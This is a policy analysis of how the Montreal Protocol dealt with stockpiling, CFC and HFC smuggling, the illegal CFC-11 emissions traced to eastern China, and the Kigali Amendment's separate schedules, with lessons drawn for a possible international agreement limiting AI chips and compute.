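
### Storing gas before the limits

Companies may also buy a product before a limit takes effect because they expect it to become scarce. This happened in the European Union before it began limiting the supply of HFCs in 2015. The EU based its limits on sales in 2009–12, so nobody could gain a larger quota by buying more in 2014. Companies still stockpiled on a scale that the Environmental Investigation Agency calls "huge". Prices peaked at six to thirteen times their 2015 level around 2018, when the EU was cutting supply by 37 percent. Stored gas was very profitable by then, but only until the stockpiles were sold.

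The Montreal Protocol's accounting makes some stockpiles visible. Gas that a country makes and stores counts as consumed in the year it was made, so the country cannot hide the stockpile without also hiding the production. Russia stockpiled CFCs in 2000 before closing its plants at the end of that year. Its reported consumption was therefore only 76 percent below the 1986 level, when it should have been zero. The secretariat listed the case in UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2002).

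The discrepancy is larger for HCFCs. From 2014 to 2024, Article 5 parties reported making 19,976 weighted tonnes more than they consumed, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). That is enough to supply them for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. Gas stored at home counts as consumption, so the difference should be exports that no Article 5 party reported importing. Some may have gone legally to richer countries, but the totals alone do not show how much.

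### Buying AI hardware before export controls

Chinese companies have similarly bought AI hardware ahead of restrictions. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion of this was for roughly 100,000 A800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States restricted the A800 as well in October 2023.

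Stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory followed in 2024. AI processors need stacks of this memory beside them to supply data quickly enough, and only a few companies make it. In August, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's memory, and in December the United States restricted sales to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had built up 13 million stacks. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each.

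Sales of chipmaking equipment rose even more abruptly. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print circuits on silicon, made 8 percent of its system sales to China in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 percent in the third, as new Dutch licensing rules were coming in. ASML said it was partly catching up on old orders. Demand for AI hardware was also growing everywhere, so Chinese companies would have bought much of it without any threat of controls.

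These buyers expected a supplier to cut them off, and buying early would not have earned them any allowance. Their behaviour resembles the European stockpiling of HFCs more than the growth of China's CFC industry. An AI agreement with a future baseline would add a second incentive to buy early. A government that expected its allowance to depend on the chips its companies owned in 2030 would want them to own as many as possible by then, even if some stood idle.

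### Why a stock of chips lasts

A company that stores ten tonnes of refrigerant and uses two a year has none left after five years. A chip keeps computing until it fails, or until its owner can no longer justify the electricity. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the company can perform:

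10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about three times the lower end of the range Stauffacher proposes for a global compute threshold. The company keeps the chips after the run, so in five years it could complete twenty such runs, for a total of about 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The memory that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had stored would be enough for sixteen clusters with the same number of chips, although an Ascend 910C is somewhat slower than the chip in this example.

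Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years a 90-day run on the same cluster would achieve what would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Companies normally replace old chips because they use more electricity per operation than new ones, but a limit on new purchases would give owners a reason to keep old chips running for longer.

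Chipmaking machines last longer still. They are the closest equivalent to a CFC plant, because one machine can help make new chips for decades if its owner can get spare parts and repairs. Suppliers therefore have some influence over these machines that they do not have over a chip already in a data centre.

A grace period for chips would therefore end differently from the one for CFCs. When developing countries stopped making CFCs in 2010, the remaining supply began to run down. A country that bought chips until the last day of a grace period would still have most of its computing power afterward and could use it for years. A treaty that limited only new purchases would do little about the chips companies had bought during the grace period.

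### Ways to discourage the rush

The simplest remedy is to set the baseline at a past date, preferably before serious negotiations began, so that buying more chips would not earn a country a larger allowance. The EU's experience suggests that some companies would still stockpile, so the limit would have to cover chips already owned as well as new ones. A past baseline also requires records. In 2002, UNEP was still waiting for 1986 data from thirteen developing countries, more than two years after it was due, and seven parties were asking to change figures for past baseline years.

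A larger problem is that a past baseline gives the largest allowances to the countries that already had the most chips. A country with no advanced chips on the chosen date would have an allowance of zero. Negotiators could fix this by giving every party a minimum allowance. A cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the example would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a minimum of a few thousand chips would let a poor country run and adapt models without bringing it close to the frontier. The minimum would have to fall as algorithms improved, and the rules would have to stop companies from pooling the allowances of several countries.

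An interim cap would limit how many chips a country could add during its grace period. The Protocol's cap of 0.3 kilograms per person was too high to restrain the large producers, so a cap on chips would need to start close to what each country already had. Even a growth limit of 20 percent a year would let a stock of 100,000 chips reach almost 250,000 in five years. Counting chips alone would also encourage companies to replace slow chips with fast ones, so inspectors should weight each chip by its speed, much as the Protocol weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer.

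Either kind of limit would depend on registration. Each party would declare its advanced chips, stored memory and chipmaking machines when it joined, and later report any it bought, sold or scrapped. Idle chips would count in full, like Russia's stored CFCs. Registration alone would not stop anyone from buying more, and companies might conceal chips or rent computing power abroad. But any undeclared chips inspectors found would be a clear violation.

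Paying to retire CFC plants worked partly because the plants were cheap. At the price reported in 2023, buying back 100,000 A800s would cost around $1 billion, nearly seven times what the Fund paid to close China's entire CFC industry. Newer chips cost much more, and owners would also want compensation for lost business. Buybacks might still make sense for a smaller country with one or two large clusters. As with HFCs, only equipment that the country had registered before a cut-off date should qualify, because otherwise companies would buy chips to sell them back.

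The buyer would also have to ensure that the chips stayed out of use. When the Fund paid to close HCFC plants, it could require the owners to dismantle their production lines and forbid them to switch to making feedstock. The AI equivalent of that switch would be an owner promising to stop training frontier models and use the same chips only to run existing ones. The chips could return to training within hours, so a buyer who paid for that promise would have to monitor them constantly, whereas a buyer who paid to have the chips destroyed would need only one inspection.

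## CFC smuggling between countries with different deadlines

During the grace period, CFCs stayed legal and cheap in developing countries for years after richer countries had banned or heavily taxed them. In the late 1990s, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a dealer could buy CFC-12, a common refrigerant, for about $2 a kilogram in China and sell it in the European Union for $35 by calling it recycled. That left about $33,000 a tonne for shipping and profit.

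Demand outlasted the bans because people kept their old refrigerators and car air conditioners, which needed CFCs for refills. The United States also taxed CFCs to speed up the change to substitutes. By October 1994 the tax was $4.35 a pound ($9.59 a kilogram), which ACHR News, a trade paper for the air-conditioning industry, reported was more than twice the cost of making the chemicals. Smugglers who evaded the tax could undercut sellers who paid it and still make money.

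The treaty's rules on recycling also helped smugglers. Recycled CFCs did not count towards a country's production or consumption, because the parties wanted to encourage reuse. But new and recycled CFC-12 are the same compound, and customs officers often had only the seller's documents to tell them apart. Smugglers passed off new gas as recycled, declared it as some other legal chemical, or claimed that it was only in transit to another country.

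### Miami, Taifun and the Indian border

The first large wave of smuggled CFCs reached the United States shortly before its production ban took effect in 1996. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95, much of it through Miami. A customs agent there ranked CFCs second only to drugs among goods smuggled through the city. Most of the gas was Russian and passed through European brokers, who declared that it was going to Latin America or the Caribbean. This was plausible because developing countries there could still import CFCs legally. The manager of one Florida shipping company went to prison for five years after the company imported more than 3,000 tonnes and filed false papers showing that it had re-exported the gas.

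European officials were slower to notice the smuggling. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of supposedly recycled CFCs from Russia, which still produced new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover used ones. Industry analysts estimated the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

In the best-documented European case, a German company called Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. It declared the chemicals as a legal substitute and told customers they were recycled stocks from the German military. A Belgian buyer became suspicious in 1997 and had the gas tested. The gas contained no impurities, so it could not have been recycled. The authorities then intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. In 2001 Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent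 to €230,000, roughly the gross margin on six or seven tonnes of CFC-12 at the prices above.

Smuggling into developing countries became noticeable around the time of their own freeze in July 1999. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman 2001), an EIA report based partly on fieldwork at the India-Nepal border, estimated that smugglers brought 880 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals into India between early 1999 and March 2000, or about 12 percent of national consumption. India charged a 54 percent import tax on CFCs and Nepal about 5 percent. Traders shipped the gas legally through Indian ports to Nepal, then carried it back into India in small loads.

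Nepal's trade figures partly support this account. The country imported more than 422 tonnes of CFCs between January 1999 and June 2000, when it needed about 50 tonnes a year. That leaves a surplus of nearly 350 tonnes, or about 40 percent of the estimate for India. If the estimate is right, the rest must have come by other routes. Clark and Newman also describe seizures of gas from Bangladesh and of falsely declared shipments at Indian inland ports. In the Nepali Times, a spokesman for Nepal's side denied that CFCs were leaving the country and said Indian customs would share the blame if they were. The denial is hard to accept, because the same newspaper reported elsewhere that officials had seized 74 tons of smuggled CFC-12 and HCFCs at the border town of Birganj in 2001.

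### Whether the grace period caused the smuggling

In its history of the trade, the EIA argues that the treaty "created fertile conditions" for smuggling by making richer countries cut first while production in developing countries grew. China is the best evidence for this view. By the late 1990s it had replaced Russia as the main source of contraband, and only the grace period allowed its factories to run. In 1997 the EIA set up a front company and asked Chinese traders for CFCs to sell in Europe, and one trader offered to supply false recycling certificates with the gas.

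Most of the CFCs smuggled into the United States in 1994–95 came from Russia, which had no grace period. Russia was subject to the same limits as the United States, including the complete ban from January 1996, but it kept its CFC plants open until the end of 2000. American taxes, weak checks on recycled CFCs and a Russian industry that needed buyers explain this smuggling better than developing countries' grace period does, although the grace period did let smugglers falsely declare those countries as the destination.

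India and Nepal also shared a schedule, since both were Article 5 parties. India made about 23,700 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, while Clark and Newman's figures imply that it used only about 7,300 tonnes a year, so it was not short of them. The difference between the two countries' import taxes is a more likely cause of the smuggling than the freeze. Customs papers showed that much of the smuggled gas came from European factories, which the treaty still allowed to supply developing countries. A large plant in the Netherlands sold about 80 percent of its output to local brokers, supposedly for export to Article 5 parties, but the gas was hard to trace to its final destination.

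This European production was a side effect of the grace period. By the early 2000s these factories were making more than the importers needed, and in 2005 the parties called for faster cuts. An AI agreement that let companies export chips to states with later deadlines would face a similar problem, because buyers could resell the chips, as some already do in violation of American export controls.

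The baseline rule also contributed to smuggling. Bangladesh imported 181 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1994 and 832 in 1997, the last of the years that determined its allowance. Clark and Newman argue that the higher baseline let Bangladesh import far more than it needed and left a surplus for the black market.

The grace period caused some of the smuggling, particularly from China, but a single deadline would not have prevented the rest. It might even have increased smuggling, because China and India would probably have stayed out of the treaty. Their factories would have had no limits, and their exporters would have had the same incentive to sell abroad at high prices.

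### How much the smugglers moved

Clark and Newman estimated the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s at around 20,000 tonnes a year, or more than 12 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. EIA's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* later estimated it at 40,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, or 20 percent of all trade in CFCs, worth around $500 million.

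Legal production fell by far more than the amount smuggled. By 1999 the world was making about 900,000 fewer tonnes of CFCs a year than in 1986, and the illegal trade equalled about 2 to 4 percent of that reduction, depending on the estimate. These percentages overstate the damage, because much of the contraband came from factories whose output was already included in the production figures. Smuggling moved this gas to countries that had banned it and gave factories a reason to make more, but it did not add a further 20,000 tonnes to the world total.

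Smuggling mattered more within particular countries. Around 2000, illegal imports into the Philippines equalled about 75 percent of legitimate consumption, or 1,500 tonnes a year, and around 80 percent of Vietnam's CFC-12 imports were illegal. *CFC smuggling key challenge in Asia, study says* (Tan 2008) reproduced a 2006 estimate that 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year were smuggled into developing countries in Asia and the Pacific. By then, Article 5 parties had to halve their output to about 54,000 tonnes, so the smuggled CFCs equalled 13 to 26 percent of their permitted output. Cheap illegal gas also delayed the change to substitutes. In the Philippines, some garages switched car air conditioners from a legal substitute back to CFC-12.

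All these totals are rough, and many come from a campaign group that wants stricter enforcement. Seizures suggest either a much smaller trade or very poor detection. Parties reported 559 cases to the treaty's secretariat between 2002 and early 2023, involving about 1,781 tonnes. The EIA counted 5,866 tonnes in publicly reported seizures over the same period, which is less than the lowest estimate for Asia and the Pacific in 2006 alone.

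### Task forces and import licences

The United States responded first. In 1994 its environmental, tax and customs agencies formed a joint group with help from the chemical industry, whose legal sales the smugglers were undercutting. A larger task force in 1995 added the FBI and the Department of Justice. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants were convicted or pleaded guilty. The sentences included a total of 76 years in prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution. Investigators seized only 900 tonnes of CFCs, so the prosecutions probably achieved more by deterring other importers than by removing the gas from the market.

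The European Union instead banned the sale and use of CFCs and halons, with a few exceptions. Once nearly all sales were illegal, an inspector who found CFCs for sale no longer had to prove where they came from. Clark and Newman judged in 2001 that these measures had mostly ended large-scale smuggling into the United States and the EU, though both remained attractive markets. By then, smugglers were finding more business in developing countries, where customs services had less money and training.

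At their ninth annual meeting, in Montreal in September 1997, the parties agreed on a licensing system for imports and exports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). Article 4B required each party to license all trade in new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals by 2000. If an exporting country licensed 50 tonnes to Nepal but Nepal had licensed only 20, officials could compare records and stop the shipment. Before this, many countries had no legal basis for seizing such a shipment.

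The licensing system took time to work. Only 63 parties had ratified the amendment by August 2001. Nepal introduced licences in February 2001, with a limit of 26 tonnes for the year. Traders had already arranged bank credit for 368 tonnes in the week between the cabinet's approval of the rules and their publication. In 2005, a trader in China told EIA investigators that he had used up his export licence but could still ship CFCs under another name.

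Licences worked better when governments checked them with each other. In 2006 UNEP set up an informal system that lets an exporting country ask the importing country whether it has approved a shipment. Checks reported for a 2019 award to customs officers stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade between 11 countries, over twice what the American task force had seized in five years. A joint operation by 21 countries in Asia and the Pacific seized another 796 tonnes between 2006 and 2009. The closure of China's last CFC plants in 2007 probably reduced smuggling more than the checks or the joint operation did, because it removed the main source.

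### The return of CFC-11

After the grace period ended in 2010, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year, because only old foam and equipment should have been releasing it. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013.

Scientists can calculate emissions from such measurements because they know roughly how quickly the atmosphere destroys the gas:

Emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the atmosphere

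Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from how fast the amount in the atmosphere falls. For example, if 90,000 tonnes break down in a year but the total falls by only 20,000, then 70,000 tonnes must have been emitted. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues used this method to show that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from East Asia, according to *Chilling News*, a commentary by the American environmental group NRDC.

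Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, where emissions in 2014–17 were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 in polluted air. The researchers used weather data to simulate where that air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

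Air samples could not show who was using the gas. EIA investigators interviewed 21 Chinese companies in the foam industry, and 18 said they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The treaty's own reporting had not revealed the problem, but officials in Shandong had warned in 2016, two years before foreign scientists announced it, that the industry was still using large volumes of illegally produced CFC-11.

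China began a nationwide crackdown and closed some illegal factories. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the results, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year:

| | World emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–17 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global decline by 2019, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest took place, because large areas of the world are out of range of any suitable monitoring station.

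The crackdown may not explain all of the decline in emissions. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also measured two chemicals associated with making CFC-11. Emissions of both chemicals fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017–18. Some factories may therefore have stopped making CFC-11 before the first paper appeared in May 2018.

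Estimates of the total also vary. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 faster than scientists had assumed, so emissions must have been higher to produce the same measurements. It puts unexpected emissions at 23,200 tonnes a year in 2014–16. Production was probably higher still, since foam traps most of the gas and releases it slowly. NOAA estimates that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in products worldwide. If production has stopped, the damage to the ozone layer should be small, because the episode will add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere.

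Different deadlines cannot explain the illegal production of CFC-11 in China, because developed and developing countries had been under the same ban since 2010. Better border controls would not have caught it either, because factories in China both made and used the gas. Foreign scientists discovered it because CFC-11 spreads around the world, so they could measure it without China's permission. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show which model its chips are training, so inspectors would need access to the building or its records.

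### HFC smuggling and the gaps in licensing

Smuggling resumed when governments restricted the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. In 2010 an American company was convicted of illegally importing 418 tonnes of an HCFC, worth almost $4 million. The EU began limiting HFCs in 2015, nine years before China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs, and there were reports of illegal imports by 2016. Authorities in Europe seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020.

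In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal HFCs could make up as much as 30 percent of the market (EIA 2025). Companies that lose sales to smugglers have a reason to estimate high, but the figure is at least plausible, because a 2019 survey of car repair shops by the government of the German state of Hesse found that about 25 percent of the most common car refrigerant was illegal. The EIA calculates that smugglers make more than €20,000 in profit on each tonne of HFCs. In one industry estimate from 2020, a smuggler could earn €200,000 from a single shipment, while the fine could be as low as €5,000.

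The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/10* records that 162 of the 169 countries bound by the HFC rules had reported setting up a licensing system. In 2025 the secretariat reviewed 100 systems and found that many lacked basic features. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which Article 4B makes compulsory. Just 29 issued a separate licence for each shipment, and about a quarter covered goods in transit, although smugglers had been sending CFCs through Dubai and Singapore since the 1990s. Since 2019, around 80 parties a year have failed to report where their imports came from, which makes it harder to compare importers' and exporters' records of the same trade. Countries only have to report that they have a system, and nobody independently checks whether it works.

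China told the Ozone Secretariat that tips from within the industry led it to four illegal HCFC producers in 2020, according to the secretariat's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties*. Officials seized 63 tonnes, destroyed the production equipment and fined each producer 1 million yuan.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) includes proposed improvements from two groups of countries. African states wanted a checklist for licensing systems and a study of free software for customs services. Australia, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland wanted parties to track chemicals through free-trade zones and report the sources of their imports. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties met in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree, even on voluntary tools, and postponed the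 matter until 2027. They also failed to agree on new atmospheric monitoring stations in the Global South, partly because they could not settle the arrangements for host countries.

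## The Kigali Amendment's separate schedules for two groups of developing countries

The Montreal Protocol set one CFC schedule for all developing countries, whatever their climate or income. When the parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they gave ten developing countries later deadlines than the rest and also split the developed countries into two groups. The treaty had never divided either category before, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016).

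According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was then growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. Many uses of HFCs had substitutes, but some did not, so the parties agreed to cut HFCs steeply without banning them.

### The four schedules

The later group of developing countries consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. The earlier group contains the other 137 developing countries, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018). It includes China, the largest producer of HFCs. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have easier initial requirements than the other developed countries.

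The table shows how each group calculates its baseline and what percentage of that baseline a party may produce or consume. The developing countries' terms come from UNEP's text of Article 5, and the developed countries' terms from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| | Most developed countries | Russia and four others | Earlier developing group | Later developing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference years for HFCs | 2011–13 | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
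| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second limit | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third limit | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth limit | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

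Russia and its four partners catch up with other developed countries by 2029. The two groups of developing countries share a limit of 90 percent from 2032 to 2034, but the later group then falls behind again until 2047, when its limit drops from 70 percent to 15 percent. More than half of its total reduction is due that year, 31 years after the governments agreed to it.

### What the later schedule is worth

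A developing country calculates its baseline for consumption as follows:

Baseline = average HFC consumption in the three reference years + 0.65 × HCFC baseline

The HCFC baseline is the country's average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010. Negotiators included it because countries giving up HCFCs would need HFCs for some of the same equipment. The amendment converts every gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so a tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

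Suppose a country consumed 10 million tonnes (Mt) of HFCs in 2020, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, and its consumption rises by 1 Mt every year. Its consumption averages 11 Mt in 2020–22 and 15 Mt in 2024–26. Its HCFC baseline of 20 Mt adds 13 Mt to its HFC baseline in either group. Its HFC baseline is therefore 24 Mt in the earlier group and 28 Mt in the later one.

The later group has no limit at all before 2028, so a fair comparison of total allowances has to start then. From 2028 to 2050 the country could consume:

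Earlier group: 24 × (1 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2) = 24 × 13.6 = 326.4 Mt

Later group: 28 × (4 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.15) = 28 × 16.6 = 464.8 Mt

| Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 28 |
| Final allowance per year | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Total allowance, 2028–50 | 326.4 | 464.8 |

Being in the later group gives the country an extra 138.4 Mt, or 42 percent more. Slightly more than half of this comes from the slower schedule and the rest from the higher baseline. In return, its final allowance is 0.6 Mt a year lower. At that rate, it would take about 230 years after 2050 to offset the extra 138.4 Mt.

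Whether the final allowance is lower in the later group depends on how fast consumption grows. If the country averaged 19 Mt in 2024–26, its baseline would be 32 Mt and its final allowance 4.8 Mt, the same as in the earlier group. Consumption would have to grow by about 15 percent a year between the two sets of reference years to reach that level, which is the top of the range for growth in world consumption in 2016.

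### Heat, cost and the bargaining in Kigali

The official reason for the later group is that some substitutes work less well in very hot countries and the parties expected better ones to take longer to develop, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a July draft of its anniversary briefing. In Kigali, the United Arab Emirates said finding suitable alternatives for hot countries would require exceptional efforts that its government could not manage alone. It wanted the Multilateral Fund to help pay, although it had met its earlier obligations without the Fund's money.

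The other argument was about cost. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Egypt and several others asked the treaty's expert panel to estimate every cost of giving up HFCs, because the panel's figures covered only converting factories. The panel had compared the schedules that India, the European Union, the North American countries and a group of island states had proposed for developing countries. India's schedule would have avoided about 26 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and cost the Fund $9.3–14.2 billion, while the North American schedule would have avoided about 76 billion tonnes for $3.4–5.3 billion.

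India's plan would thus have cost nearly eight times as much per tonne avoided, probably because a longer delay gives companies time to build more HFC-using factories that the Fund would later have to pay to convert. The higher cost was a good reason for donors not to give every developing country the terms India wanted.

In July 2016 the parties were discussing six groups of developing countries. In Kigali, Kuwait presented a joint proposal from the developing countries for two sets of baseline years. China said that these countries' positions varied widely and that each country could choose the years that suited it. Canada objected that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which set. The parties settled this by naming the ten members of the later group in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which they adopted alongside the amendment.

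The decision told the expert panel to review the available technology four or five years before 2028, so that the parties could consider postponing the ten countries' later freeze by another two years if demand was growing too quickly. India also warned against giving the two groups different financial treatment, and the Fund supports both. It can pay for patents and royalties, which partly answers India's 1990 complaint about access to substitutes. It can also compensate producers for the profits they lose when they close plants.

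Russia said it could not accept a freeze before 2021 because it needed about three years to bring the amendment into force and write the regulations. Russia and its four partners would not agree to anything without a larger HCFC component in their baseline, and they got it. Russia also wanted contributions to the Fund for HFC projects to be voluntary. The European Union refused because many developing countries had agreed to the amendment only because of the funding, and the five countries settled for having their objection recorded.

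### The exemption for very hot countries

The parties also addressed heat more directly by creating a separate exemption for high temperatures. A country qualifies if its peak monthly temperature averages above 35°C for at least two months a year over ten consecutive years. The decision lists 34 countries that may use the exemption, which covers only three types of large or ducted air conditioner. The exemption starts with the freeze and lasts four years, after which a country has to apply again. Every four years the expert panel checks whether suitable alternatives have appeared and recommends types of equipment to add or remove.

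A country that uses the exemption must report the exempt gas separately, and the Fund will not pay to replace that gas while the exemption lasts. The parties also agreed to postpone compliance proceedings in 2025 and 2026 against countries that exceeded their HCFC limits because of the same air conditioners, provided that those countries kept to the schedule for other uses.

The American climate policy centre C2ES (2016) argued before the Kigali meeting that narrow, temporary exemptions had made parties more willing to accept strict schedules for ozone-depleting chemicals. A government worried about one difficult use can sign if it knows it will not have to solve that problem by the deadline.

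Only eight members of the earlier group gave notice that they intended to use the HFC exemption, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption*, and at least four (Benin, Chad, Egypt and Eritrea) later withdrew. While preparing its national plan for reducing HFCs, Benin found that it did not need the exemption. The loss of funding may have discouraged others, and a generous baseline made the exemption less necessary. Members of the later group that want to use it must give notice by the start of 2027.

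The list of eligible countries also weakens the official explanation for the two schedules. It includes 25 countries from the earlier group, among them Mali, Niger and Senegal, which got no extra years. It leaves out India, the most populous member of the later group. The test averages across a country's whole area, so it can exclude a large country where many people live in extreme heat. Even so, if heat had decided the schedules, most of the listed countries would have been in the later group.

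### Ratification and the 2024 freeze

By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, *10 Years After Kigali*, 2026). The five African countries that have not ratified it are Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. Algeria, Libya and Sudan are eligible for the high-temperature exemption, but it has not been enough to get them to ratify. War in Libya and Sudan may have mattered more.

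Almost all parties have met their first targets. All but one of the developed countries that had ratified had made the required cuts, and nearly every country in the earlier developing group stayed within its baseline in 2024. A few had to correct their baselines after better data revealed mistakes in their first reports.

The 2024 freeze was an easy test, however, because the HCFC component set many countries' limits far above their current HFC use. The example country above would have consumed 14 Mt in 2024 against a limit of 24 Mt. If its consumption kept rising by 1 Mt a year, it would not exceed its limit until 2032. Real consumption may rise faster as countries finish phasing out HCFCs. The cuts of the 2030s will test compliance much more than the freeze has. The European Union said in Kigali that the 65 percent HCFC component was meant to help countries comply.

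The Ozone Secretariat also points out that HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, before any of their limits applied, and calls this a significant achievement. But 2022 was the last year that counted towards the earlier group's baselines, so companies had the same incentive to expand before that date as CFC producers had in the 1990s. The pandemic could also explain the peak. It depressed consumption in some countries in 2020 and 2021, and the parties considered a proposal to deal with the low baselines that resulted. A recovery in 2022 would have produced a peak even if nobody had tried to raise a baseline.

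The later group has not faced a limit yet. Its last reference year ends on 31 December 2026, and until then a company in India or Saudi Arabia that buys more HFCs adds to its country's future allowance. The Ozone Secretariat will establish the baselines from 2027, once the countries have reported all three reference years.

Funding may fall short before the later group's freeze in 2028. The expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The smaller budget may not immediately stop projects, because the Environmental Investigation Agency complained in 2025 that the Fund was not spending the money it had. But the treaty lets a developing country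 report that it cannot meet its HFC limits because of inadequate funding, as it could with CFCs, and a budget far below the panel's estimate would support such a claim.

### Did the tiers win participation or reward hard bargaining?

Having two schedules arguably kept one group's demands from weakening the whole agreement. The parties wanted consensus, and India and the Gulf states would not accept the dates that most developing countries could. A single schedule would probably have had to be later for everyone, which could have meant much higher emissions. The panel estimated that developing countries would have avoided only about a third as many emissions under India's proposal as under the North American one. With two groups, China and more than a hundred other countries could start in 2024 while India waited until 2028.

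India's ratification fits this account, although India also had other reasons to join. The Fund pays for much of the transition, and the amendment will eventually restrict HFC trade with non-parties. IGSD (2016), a climate institute in Washington, also expected early cuts in developed countries to make substitutes cheaper by the time developing countries needed them. The prospect of cheaper substitutes gave India a reason to join, but also to want as late a date as possible.

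The treatment of the more flexible countries suggests that bargaining mattered more than need in deciding who got extra time. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted to freeze HFCs in 2025, and Thailand feared that its industry would not be ready by 2024. Indonesia had a mandate for the 2025 date from a national consultation that included industry, but said it would not block consensus. All three got a 2024 freeze and a note of their views in the meeting report. Many African, Latin American and island states wanted earlier action than the final deal required. The ten members of the later group held out and got four more years, although Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are far richer than most countries in the earlier group.

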